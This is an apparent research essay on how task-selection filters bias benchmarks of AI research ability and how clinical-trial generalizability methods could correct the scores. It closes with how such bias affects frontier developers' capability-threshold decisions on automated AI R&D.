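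For AI research, the claim being tested can define the population of tasks to sample from. Someone who says that agents can do half of a company's research must already have some body of work in mind. To write a sampling plan, they have to specify what that work includes, and critics can then object to the definition or propose another.

Deciding how much each task should count is harder. Choosing which model to train might take a few people an afternoon but determine what a hundred others do for the next three months. Weighting tasks by hours gives that decision very little influence on the overall average. Testers should also publish the success rate for each kind of work, so that readers can see whether agents fail at the decisions that matter most.

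### Work that changes as AI takes it over

Researchers stop doing the tasks that AI does well, which changes the population of tasks being sampled. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their hours coding and 40% choosing experiments, and agents succeed at 80% of the coding tasks and 20% of the choices. Weighted by hours, the overall success rate is 56%. A year later, agents succeed at 90% and 30%, but they now do most of the coding, so researchers spend only 20% of their hours on it. A new sample weighted by current hours gives an overall rate of 42%, although agents have improved at both kinds of work.

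Testers can avoid this by also keeping the old mix of work, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. With the original weights, the overall rate rises from 56% to 66%. The fixed mix measures how much better AI has become at the work people used to do, while the current mix measures how much of people's remaining work it could take over. A fixed mix eventually goes out of date, especially if AI systems start doing research in new ways, so testers would have to draw a new one every year or so.

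### Cost and secrecy

Representative design is laborious. Brunswik admitted that his study of one student had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time". Even researchers who said they followed him often avoided the work. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from his tradition that used invented cases. Researchers combined the features of the cases systematically in 33 of these studies and tried to reproduce the combinations found in real life in only three.

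AI companies already keep some of the necessary records, and agents could help restore old projects. Expert grading would probably be the main expense. If two experts each spent three hours per task, grading 150 tasks would take 900 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. That is a lot for an academic group, but not for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because companies least want outsiders to see the most important research tasks. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could draw and grade the sample there and publish the success rates but not the tasks. The company might still withhold certain tasks, which would bias the selection again. To limit this bias, the evaluators should draw the sample before the company sees it and publish how many tasks the company withheld from each stratum.

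### When an artificial test is enough

In a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments don't need to resemble real life, because they are meant to test a theory and not to predict what happens outside the laboratory. In one of his examples, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys an artificial mother made of wire and another covered in cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth one even when only the wire one supplied milk, which is hard to explain if infants love their mothers just for the food. The evidence against that theory is no weaker because wild monkeys don't have artificial mothers.

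Brunswik accepted part of this argument. He wrote that an artificial experiment can show that something is possible, and that this is often all a researcher needs. If an agent finds a new way to speed up training in a very artificial test, that shows agents can sometimes make such discoveries. Artificial tests can also show why agents fail. For example, when METR gave files meaningless names, OpenAI's o1 did better because it searched more widely.

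According to Brunswik, artificial experiments are weakest at estimating how much each of several competing influences matters in real life. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds on 80% of short tasks with clean data, 60% of tasks that are only long or only messy, and 10% of tasks that are both. A test with equal numbers of all four kinds would give an average success rate of 52.5%. But length and messiness probably go together in real research. If 70% of real tasks were both long and messy, and each of the other three kinds made up 10%, the agent would succeed on only 27% of real tasks. The artificial test would show that the agent usually fails when tasks are both long and messy, but only a sample of real work could show how often such tasks occur.

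## Correcting estimates with methods from clinical trial generalizability

Testers who can't draw a representative sample of tasks can try to correct their result afterwards. Medical statisticians developed generalizability methods for this kind of correction, because clinical trials rarely enrol a random sample of the patients doctors will later treat.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Hospitals and surgeons could take part only if they had experience with the operation and low death rates. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

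Trials select both hospitals and patients. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, the entry rules of HIV trials would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort study.

### From patients to tasks

The medical problem has the same parts as the problem with AI tests:

| | Clinical trial | Test of AI research ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A task |
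| Selection | Entry rules and consent | Task-selection filters |
| Outcome | For example, death within ten years | Success or failure |
| Features that may matter | Age, severity of disease | Length, messiness, field |
| Target population | Everyone whom doctors might treat | All the tasks that a claim covers |

Trials usually estimate a treatment effect, the difference between outcomes with and without a treatment. If age raises patients' risk by the same amount with and without the treatment, it doesn't change how much the treatment helps, and statisticians can ignore it. A benchmark score is a success rate, so any feature that makes tasks easier or harder for AI matters if it also affects which tasks are chosen. Correcting a benchmark therefore takes more information than correcting an uplift trial, where only features that change how much AI helps matter. *Transporting a prediction model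 for use in a new target population* (2021) is a closer precedent for benchmarks, because it uses data from one population to estimate a model's accuracy in another.

The right target population depends on who will use the result, as *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs* explains for medicine. A company deciding whether agents can monitor its training runs needs a different set of tasks from someone forecasting how fast the whole field will progress.

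### Three assumptions

As before, *S* is 1 if a task passes the filter and *Y* is 1 if the AI succeeds. *X* is the set of features that testers have recorded about each task. A correction is valid only under three assumptions.

The correction requires that, among tasks with the same recorded features *X*, the AI succeeds as often on the tasks that passed selection (*S* = 1) as on all of them, that is, E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1] = E[*Y* | *X*]. This condition fails if testers kept the messy tasks that looked easiest but recorded only that they were messy.

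Positivity requires that every kind of task in the target population had some chance of being included in the test, written P(*S* = 1 | *X*) > 0.

Scoring must also be comparable, so that a success in the test counts as a success at work. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed automated tests. Changing the mix of tasks can't correct that kind of error.

*Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) calls the assumptions about features and positivity "strong and untestable". For benchmarks, though, positivity is sometimes easy to check. For example, if a benchmark's written rules require code to finish in 45 minutes, slower code had no chance of being included. The assumption about features is harder to check because it concerns tasks that the AI never attempted.

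### Weighting the tasks that passed

In the earlier example, 20 of 40 tidy tasks and 3 of 60 messy tasks passed the filter. The AI scored 73% on these 23 tasks, although its true success rate on all 100 was 50%.

To correct the score, the tester weights each task that passed by 1 / P(*S* = 1 | *X*). Half of the tidy tasks passed, so each one that passed gets a weight of 2. Only one in 20 messy tasks passed, so each of those gets a weight of 20. On average, the AI succeeds on 16 tidy tasks, which count as 32, and 0.9 messy tasks, which count as 18. The weighted total is 50 successes out of 100, which is the true rate.

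The correction makes the estimate much less precise, because three tasks now stand for 60. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would carry the same amount of information:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is a task's weight. The weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 1,280, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 1,280, or about 8. The 23 tasks the tester ran are therefore about as informative as eight tasks drawn at random.

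If the AI succeeds on exactly 16 tidy tasks, the corrected estimate will be 32%, 52%, 72% or 92%, depending on whether it succeeds on none, one, two or all three of the messy ones. It will be 32% about a third of the time. The corrected estimate is right on average, but any single estimate could be badly wrong.

Sorting tasks into groups like this becomes impossible with many features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, and most benchmarks have far fewer tasks than that. Statisticians instead use logistic regression to estimate each unit's chance of selection from all its features. Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart used this method with inverse-probability weights in 2010. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010) call the estimated chance a propensity score in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*.

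A regression can't make up for a very small sample. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) reports simulations in which no method gave satisfactory results when a trial contained 2% of a target population of fewer than 30,000 people. AGENT4SCI kept 2% of a pool of 497 conference papers.

These weights apply when the test tasks came from the target population. METR wrote many of its tasks itself, so applying its results to a company's work would require combining METR's tasks with a sample of the company's. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) explains that the weights should then be based on the odds of selection. If the combined set held 20 tidy test tasks and 40 tidy company tasks, each tidy test task would get a weight of 40 / 20 = 2.

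### Predicting success on the other tasks

A tester can use the tasks that passed to build an outcome model instead of weighting them. The model predicts success from a task's features. The tester applies it to every task in the target population, including those the AI never attempted, and averages the predictions. In the example, the model predicts 80% for tidy tasks and 30% for messy ones, so the average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

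With a single yes-or-no feature, weighting and outcome modelling give the same answer. They can differ when the feature is numeric, such as task length, because the tester must choose the shape of the curve. METR's standard method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If much of the target population falls in that range, assuming a straight line could give a noticeably wrong average even if every other assumption holds.

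Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, in effect uses an outcome model with task length as its only feature. The paper combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of how long tasks take people to estimate how quickly the share of research tasks that AI can do is growing. This leaves out messiness. Tadepalli assumes that, among long tasks, the share longer than a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. Under this assumption, if messiness always shortens the horizon by the same factor, it changes the share of tasks that AI can do but not the rate at which the remaining share shrinks. The result would be wrong if the gap between tidy and messy work is widening.

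### Combining the two methods

A doubly robust estimate uses both an outcome model and weights. For a success rate, it is

(1 / *N*) · Σ [ *m*(*X*) + (*S* / *p*(*X*)) · (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) ]

where *N* is the number of tasks in the target population, *m*(*X*) is the success rate the outcome model predicts for a task, and *p*(*X*) is its estimated chance of passing the filter. The tester starts with the predictions for all *N* tasks. For the tasks that the AI attempted, the tester then works out how wrong the predictions were, and uses the weights to apply that error to the whole population.

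Suppose a tester ignores messiness in the outcome model and predicts a 73.5% success rate for every task. The AI gets 1.3 more successes than predicted on the tidy tasks, and because these tasks count double, this adds 2.6 successes. It gets 1.3 fewer than predicted on the messy tasks, which count 20 times, so this subtracts 26.1. The net correction of −23.5 successes per 100 tasks lowers the estimate from 73.5% to the true 50%.

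A tester who has the right outcome model but the wrong weights also gets 50%. The model's predictions are right on average for each kind of task, so the weighted errors average zero. If the tester leaves messiness out of both the outcome model and the weights, the estimate stays at 73.5%.

Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods on simulated populations of 100,000 or a million people, with trials averaging 1,000 to 10,000 participants. Every method gave the right answer on average when its statistical models were correct. Estimates from the outcome model varied least between simulated trials, followed closely by the doubly robust estimates. Estimates from weighting alone varied substantially more, even though the trials were many times larger than most AI benchmarks.

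They also applied the methods to a real trial that compared heart bypass surgery with drug treatment. Of 2,099 eligible patients, only 780 agreed to let chance decide their treatment. The analysis used the outcomes of those who agreed and seven features, such as age and severity of chest pain, of everyone with complete records. All the methods estimated a ten-year risk of death of about 18% with surgery and 20% with drugs alone. The similar estimates suggest that the choice of statistical model mattered little, but they aren't evidence that the seven features were the right ones, because every method relied on them.

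The bypass analysis did not need outcomes from the patients who had refused. Similarly, a benchmark designer could correct a score without running AI on any rejected task, if someone had recorded the features of those tasks.

### How different the sample is

Before correcting an estimate, a tester can measure how much the test tasks differ from the target population. Stuart and colleagues compare the average propensity score inside and outside the sample, and treat a gap of more than 0.25 standard deviations as a warning that the result will depend heavily on the statistical model. In the 100-task example, the average chance of passing is 44% among the tasks that passed and 17% among the rest, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, or about five times that threshold.

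*Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability* also mentions Elizabeth Tipton's 2014 generalizability index, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The tester groups units with similar propensity scores, multiplies each group's share of the sample by its share of the population, takes the square root of each product, and adds up the results. In the example, this gives √(0.87 × 0.40) + √(0.13 × 0.60) = 0.87. With no messy tasks in the test, the index would be 0.63.

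A test's score can be 23.5 points too high even when its index is a reassuring 0.87. Tipton's index and the propensity gap measure only how much the mix of tasks differs, but the bias also depends on how much the AI's success varies between kinds of task.

Stuart and colleagues propose another check using an outcome already known for the whole population. In their study of a behaviour programme in 37 Maryland schools, they weighted the results of schools without the programme and compared them with results across the state. Someone testing AI could do the same with the time people take to complete tasks. If the weighted average for the 23 tasks is four hours, but people took ten hours on average across all 100, according to company records, then the recorded features omit an important difference between the 23 tasks and the full set.

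Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed diagrams for deciding whether a result can carry over from one setting to another. They call this transportability, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises the idea. In a transport diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, for example from messiness to success, and a special marker points to anything that works differently in the two settings. If the only marker points to messiness, the settings differ only in how common messy tasks are, and weighting is enough. If a marker points to success, perhaps because colleagues at work judge more strictly than the scoring program, the tester needs new data from the workplace.

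### When one kind of task never passed

If no messy task had passed the filter, reweighting could not correct for the missing 60. The AI would complete 32 of the 40 tidy tasks and anywhere from 0 to 60 of the messy ones, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Running more tidy tasks would not narrow that range.

An outcome model would still produce a single number here by extrapolating beyond the tasks it was fitted to. The earlier estimate of success at writing a research paper, based on METR's messiness scores, had this weakness.

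The same problem arises with tasks longer than any in the test. Using results on short tasks to predict how far an agent will get on a long one assumes that the long task is like a series of short ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested a version of this assumption with two open reasoning models. In four experiments, each model worked on the same problem at two lengths, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps every time, so results from the short version were too optimistic even for the start of the longer one. Longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused a large part of the drop, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

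Stuart and colleagues recommend redefining the target population if some of its members could never receive the treatment. A tester could similarly limit the claim to tidy tasks and report that the AI succeeds on 80% of them. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI models that design drugs, has a similar rule. If the test compounds don't overlap enough with those the model will propose in use, evaluators should report the test result separately and not describe it as performance in use.

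### When the messy tasks that passed were easy

Weighting can also fail when every kind of task is present. In the example, the AI succeeds on 30% of all messy tasks. If the three in the test were unusually easy, with a success rate of 60%, the uncorrected score would be 77%. Weighting would lower it to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%, which removes only about a third of the error. A reader who knew that the tester had corrected for messiness might trust the 68% more than the original score.

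This can happen because a messy task is more likely to enter an automatically scored benchmark if it has a checkable answer, and such tasks may be easier for AI. Say that 12 of the 60 messy tasks have a checkable answer, and that the AI succeeds on 60% of those and 22.5% of the other 48. The average for messy tasks is still 30%, but all three that entered the benchmark came from the 12.

Recording whether each task has a checkable answer would correct the false assumption, but it would also reveal that positivity fails, because no messy task without a checkable answer was ever selected. The AI's expected successes on the other tasks come to about 39, and the 48 missing tasks could add anything from 0 to 48, so the estimate becomes a range from about 39% to 87%. Recording more features makes it more plausible that they account for the selection, but it also makes it more likely that some kind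 of task is missing.

RealSWE, the set of software tasks with complete descriptions, shows the same problem in real data. The filter lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by six points, and weighting the kept tasks to match the pool's mix of bug fixes and new features would recover only about two of those points.

### Corrections checked against known results

Corrections are hard to test because the true value for the target population is usually unknown. Allcott found an exception in programmes run by the company Opower, which mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these reports had included 8.6 million households across the United States.

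Allcott used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101. The reports had cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the early sites, but they cut it by an average of only 1.26% at the later ones. Weighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, barely better than the uncorrected figure. A linear outcome model did worse, with a prediction 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites and were more common at the later ones, so the model predicted larger savings there, but the savings were smaller.

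The predictions for individual sites were no better. They were uncorrelated with the effects that the trials later found.

Allcott gives several reasons why the early sites were unusual. Utilities in more environmentalist areas tended to adopt the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with the customers who used the most energy and expanded to others if the programme worked. Investor-owned utilities joined later, and the programme had smaller effects there, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to them. Household data on heating and house size couldn't capture all of these differences.

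Allcott had only average features for the later sites, which limited the choice of methods. But the study was in some respects an easier case than AI research, because it had ten separate trials, large samples and a treatment that varied little. AI companies probably expand their use of agents much as the utilities expanded the programme, so early results could overstate how well agents do on the remaining work, even after correcting for task length and field.

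A study of schools found a bias in the opposite direction. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) used an evaluation of Reading First, a federal reading programme, that covered every school district in 15 states. It estimated the programme's effect first in all the districts, then in only those that had taken part in another education study, as if only they had evaluated Reading First.

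*Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (Bell, Olsen and colleagues, 2016) used districts from 11 earlier studies and found that evaluations in those districts would have understated the effect by 0.10 standard deviations on average. According to *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias*, this is about as large as the bias from a fairly naive study without randomisation.

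Districts that take part in such studies are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Can External Validity Bias Be Reduced*, set out to test whether adjusting for these three features removes much of the bias. If it doesn't, they argue, evaluators may have to collect more detailed data or choose sites at random.

The energy trials overstated the effect, and the school studies would have understated it. A tester therefore can't assume that AI benchmarks are biased upwards just because their designers chose the tasks for convenience. The case for an upward bias depends on specific evidence, such as the companies' heavy training on verifiable tasks.

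### Allowing for unrecorded features

If the recorded features may not account for the selection, a tester can at least use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much that would matter. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) does this with a bias function, which specifies how much the outcomes of participants and non-participants might differ even when their recorded features are the same.

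Take the version of the example in which the three messy tasks were unusually easy and weighting gave 68%. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which the AI does worse on the 57 rejected messy tasks than on the three that passed. If the tidy tasks have no such gap, the corrected estimate is

68 − 0.57 · *d*

The estimate is 62% if *d* is 10 and 57% if *d* is 20. It falls to 50% when *d* is about 32. Nobody can calculate *d* from the test results, but readers can debate whether 32 points is plausible, which is more useful than debating whether the benchmark is "representative".

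Testers can use results from other benchmarks to choose a plausible range for *d*. In RealSWE, the model did nine points better on the excluded tasks, so *d* was about −9. If testers considered values from −10 to 40 plausible, they would report a range from 45% to 74%.

A different gap in the data is probably more common in AI research. Testers may know how much a feature of tasks affects success in the test but not how common that feature is in real work. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* gives methods for the equivalent problem in medicine. An AI might succeed at 80% of tidy tasks and 30% of messy ones. If between 40% and 80% of research tasks are messy, its overall success rate is between 60% (at 40% messy) and 40% (at 80% messy).

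Newer methods require less information about the target population. The method in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) needs only summary data, such as averages. A company might agree to publish the average length of its research tasks even if it would not release a list of them. The method measures possible bias from unrecorded factors using two quantities that researchers vary within fixed limits.

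### Few applications to AI benchmarks

Few published studies appear to apply these methods to AI benchmarks, and none of the examples below estimates success on AI research as a whole. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal methods in general are underrepresented in language model development. It suggests sensitivity analysis and partial identification, which means calculating bounds like the 32% to 92% above.

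The most direct example is *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tests models on rewritten versions of benchmark questions. Rewriting failed for some questions, so the remaining set could contain too many easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers grouped questions by difficulty, measured by the average score of all the models, and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. This corrects for the questions lost in rewriting, but not for how the benchmark's creators chose the original questions. The researchers also had the models' scores on the lost questions, which most testers lack.

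*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses a doubly robust method to correct for unrepresentative human raters and AI outputs. For example, the people who rate a health chatbot may be younger than the people who use it. The method assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) corrects an AI judge's scores and tests whether the correction still works on new systems. The correction worked for three variants of a chatbot but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, and the test detected the failure.

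Benchmarks already weight their tasks, but usually not to match a measured population. When METR fits its time horizons, it gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that choosing weights means choosing which distribution of tasks to average over. They try three sets of weights on METR's 79 task families, but assume without testing that the tasks are representative. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting each task by its share of actual use instead of weighting all tasks equally.

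To make a correction possible, a benchmark's designers would have to publish more than a list of tasks and an average score:

- the features of every candidate task, including the rejected ones, recorded before any AI attempts it
- the rule that removed each candidate, and the chance of selection wherever the designers drew tasks at random
- the result of every run on every task
- expert grades for some of the automatically scored work, to check that the scores are comparable

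METR already publishes results for individual runs, and Zhong and colleagues published counts for each stage of AGENT4SCI's selection. The largest gap is in data on researchers' actual work. To fill it, a company would have to publish what share of their time its researchers spend on each kind of work, and describe that work by the same features as the benchmark tasks.

Designers could also test a few of the tasks that their rules exclude. In the 100-task example, a test with 9 tidy tasks and 14 messy ones, drawn at random within each kind, would have an effective sample size of almost 23 instead of 8. The 11 extra messy tasks might need expert grading. If two experts each spent three hours on every task, grading would take 66 hours.

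## What biased estimates do to safety decisions

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has committed to further safety measures. When a model is close to the threshold, a bias of a few percentage points in the estimate of its ability can change whether the developer applies those measures.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways for the company to reach its threshold. One is full automation, which means its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

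The other is "dramatic acceleration". It applies only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

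Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year's gain would be about 81-fold. Anthropic clarified the wording in April because readers could have thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

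The July revision dealt with another ambiguity. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might be no faster than before. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

Anthropic doesn't use a single test to decide whether it has crossed the threshold. In 2024, the company replaced prespecified tests with a written case that its models were far enough from its thresholds, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case in February 2026 relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

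The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches the higher level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI uses automated tests as a first indication and can follow them with deeper investigations, such as expert assessments.

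The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level requires AI progress to have sped up substantially compared with historical rates. Google DeepMind sets no number for "substantially", so two people who agree on the evidence could still disagree about whether a model has reached that level. The automation level requires a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests meant to alert it before a model reaches either level.

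### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A developer can use a low test score to rule out danger. If an AI system can't do short tasks with clean data and a clear goal, it presumably can't do messy research either. METR made this argument in its RE-Bench report. The argument works if the filters used to choose tasks favour AI, because the system's success rate across all research work is then lower than its score. It is weaker if the filters favour people, for example because the designer kept only tasks that current models fail.

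A developer can also use a high score to conclude that a system is dangerous, and then the bias has the opposite effect. Filters that favour AI can produce a high score for a system that would fail at most real research. If the filters favour people, a high score is stronger evidence of danger.

To use both arguments, a developer needs limits on the bias, not its exact value. If *s* is the score and *b* is the bias, the true success rate is *s* − *b*. Suppose the danger threshold is a true rate of 50%, and everyone agrees that the bias is between −5 and +25 percentage points. A score below 45% then rules out danger, since the true rate is at most five points higher. A score of 75% or more means the threshold has been reached. Scores in between don't settle the question, and this undecided zone spans 30 points because the range of possible biases does. Better evidence about the bias would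 narrow that range, so more scores would settle the question.

Even a sound argument for ruling out full automation doesn't rule out acceleration, because an AI system that can't do research alone may still speed up people who can. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

Anthropic's September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 addresses both possibilities. Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low because the model was still far less capable than Anthropic's human researchers and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The first reason is evidence against full automation. The second is less reassuring, because staying on a trend towards the threshold still means eventually crossing it.

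### When tests stop ruling anything out

Once a test is saturated, meaning that the best systems get nearly full marks, it may no longer show whether a system is below a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on all research, tidy tasks make up 40% of research, and AI systems do no better on messy tasks than on tidy ones. A system that scores 20% on a test of tidy tasks then has an overall success rate between 8% and 20%, which is below the threshold. If a later system scores 95%, its overall rate is between 38% and 95%, so it could be on either side of the threshold.

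Saturated tests also hide progress. Take the hypothetical system from earlier, for which each doubling of task length lowers the input to the logistic function by 0.6. If its time horizon doubles, its success rate rises from 50% to 65% on tasks of one length, but only from 98% to 98.9% on shorter tasks. On a test with 100 tasks, that is about 15 more successes if all the tasks are the longer ones, and about one more if they are all the shorter ones. A developer who saw the score rise by one point might conclude that little had changed, although the system could now handle tasks twice as long.

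The best agent has already solved all 39 tasks in the revised CORE-Bench, and Anthropic said in an earlier system card that all of its AI R&D evaluations were close to saturation. Harder tasks could rule out danger again, but only until models can do those too. Longer tasks also take more time to write, while models are improving faster.

Evaluators now rely more on judgment, as METR did when it considered Mythos 5.2 unlikely to fully automate AI research. The model had done well on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR also used a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Such judgments can account for messy work, but outsiders can't easily check them.

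### Measuring acceleration instead

A company can avoid having to choose research tasks to test by measuring how fast its models improve. If they start improving twice as fast, that speed-up includes AI's effect on every part of the research, even parts that a program couldn't have scored. The measurement also accounts for work that AI can't do, because that work limits the speed-up.

Task selection affects measurements of the models. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, but METR's published estimate is based mainly on benchmarks and covers only well-specified tasks.

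The choice of baseline creates another uncertainty. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year on average before AI contributed much, by 13 points a year in its fastest sustained period, and by 20 points a year now. Progress would be twice as fast as the average but only about 1.5 times as fast as the earlier peak. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the peak. METR used an earlier period that it thinks may have been unusually slow, so its estimate of the speedup may be too high for applying that policy.

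A company also has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. A benchmark of research tasks avoids this problem because testers can see which tasks the AI completed.

Finally, it takes months to measure a rate of progress, and each new model can change the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before METR's findings, and about 1.7 in a Haiku model's system card. Adding data from newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders who can measure only public models will tend to notice an acceleration later than the company does.

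### "May imminently meet"

According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's August public risk report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold. When an estimate is near a threshold, readers need to know how close and how uncertain it is, because small changes in the analysis can move it across.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

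On November 2, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its planned share sale. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

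Four days later, Cotra argued from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. This was a personal opinion, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration easily meets the policy's test for AI's contribution, which requires only that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The doubling itself is much less certain. METR's estimate from the index is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above two is roughly 40% to 55%, depending on whether the curve is centred on the estimate or on the middle of the interval. This calculation doesn't allow for the choice of baseline or for bias in the benchmarks, either of which could make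 the estimate too high.

However, the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. If Anthropic expects its next models to double the rate, it has already met that part of the definition. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but the published evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

### Acting too late and acting needlessly

If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the models concerned and omits important information from its public version. It doesn't automatically have to stop development. It has committed itself to delays in two situations:

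- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

If some competitors have such models but weak protections, neither commitment applies. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. So pausing needlessly could reduce safety as well as cost money.

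Acting too late becomes more dangerous as AI improves faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, the longest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports. The company also publishes earlier updates for models that are significantly more capable or risky, but it must first recognise that a model is one of these. Better security and monitoring take time to build, so a company that waits for certainty may not have them when it needs them.

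Suppose a company has promised to add new safeguards once agents can do 60% of its research tasks. Its testers correct their benchmark score and report a range of 45% to 74%, as in the sensitivity analysis described earlier. The midpoint is 59.5%, so a manager who looked only at the midpoint would not add the safeguards.

Now suppose that using the safeguards loses the company 10 units whether or not they are needed, and prevents a loss of 100 units if agents have passed 60%. The company should act if the chance that agents have passed 60% is above 10%. If every value in the range is equally likely, that chance is 14/29, or about 48%. The expected loss is about 48 units from waiting and 10 from acting, so the company should act even though the midpoint of the range is below 60%.

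The result depends on how much harm each choice would do. If the safeguards would do 60 units of harm, perhaps because they would let a less careful competitor take the lead, waiting would do less harm on average. Two people can therefore agree on the corrected estimate and still disagree about what to do. Testers should report the range and let whoever makes the decision weigh the harms, instead of choosing a cautious-looking number that mixes the estimate with a judgment about harm.

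The company could also pay for more testing. Suppose expert grading of some messy tasks would cost 2 units and show for certain whether agents had passed the threshold. The company would then pay for safeguards only if it needed them, and the expected cost would be 2 + 0.48 × 10, or about 6.8 units, which is less than the cost of acting immediately. But if a tenth of the possible loss could occur during testing, the expected cost would rise to about 11.6 units. In that case, the company should introduce the safeguards first and then test to decide whether to keep them.

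### What an evaluation report should disclose

Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to include the results of capability tests and other relevant evidence, but its list of required contents doesn't mention how testers chose the tasks. A reader needs this information to judge the bias.

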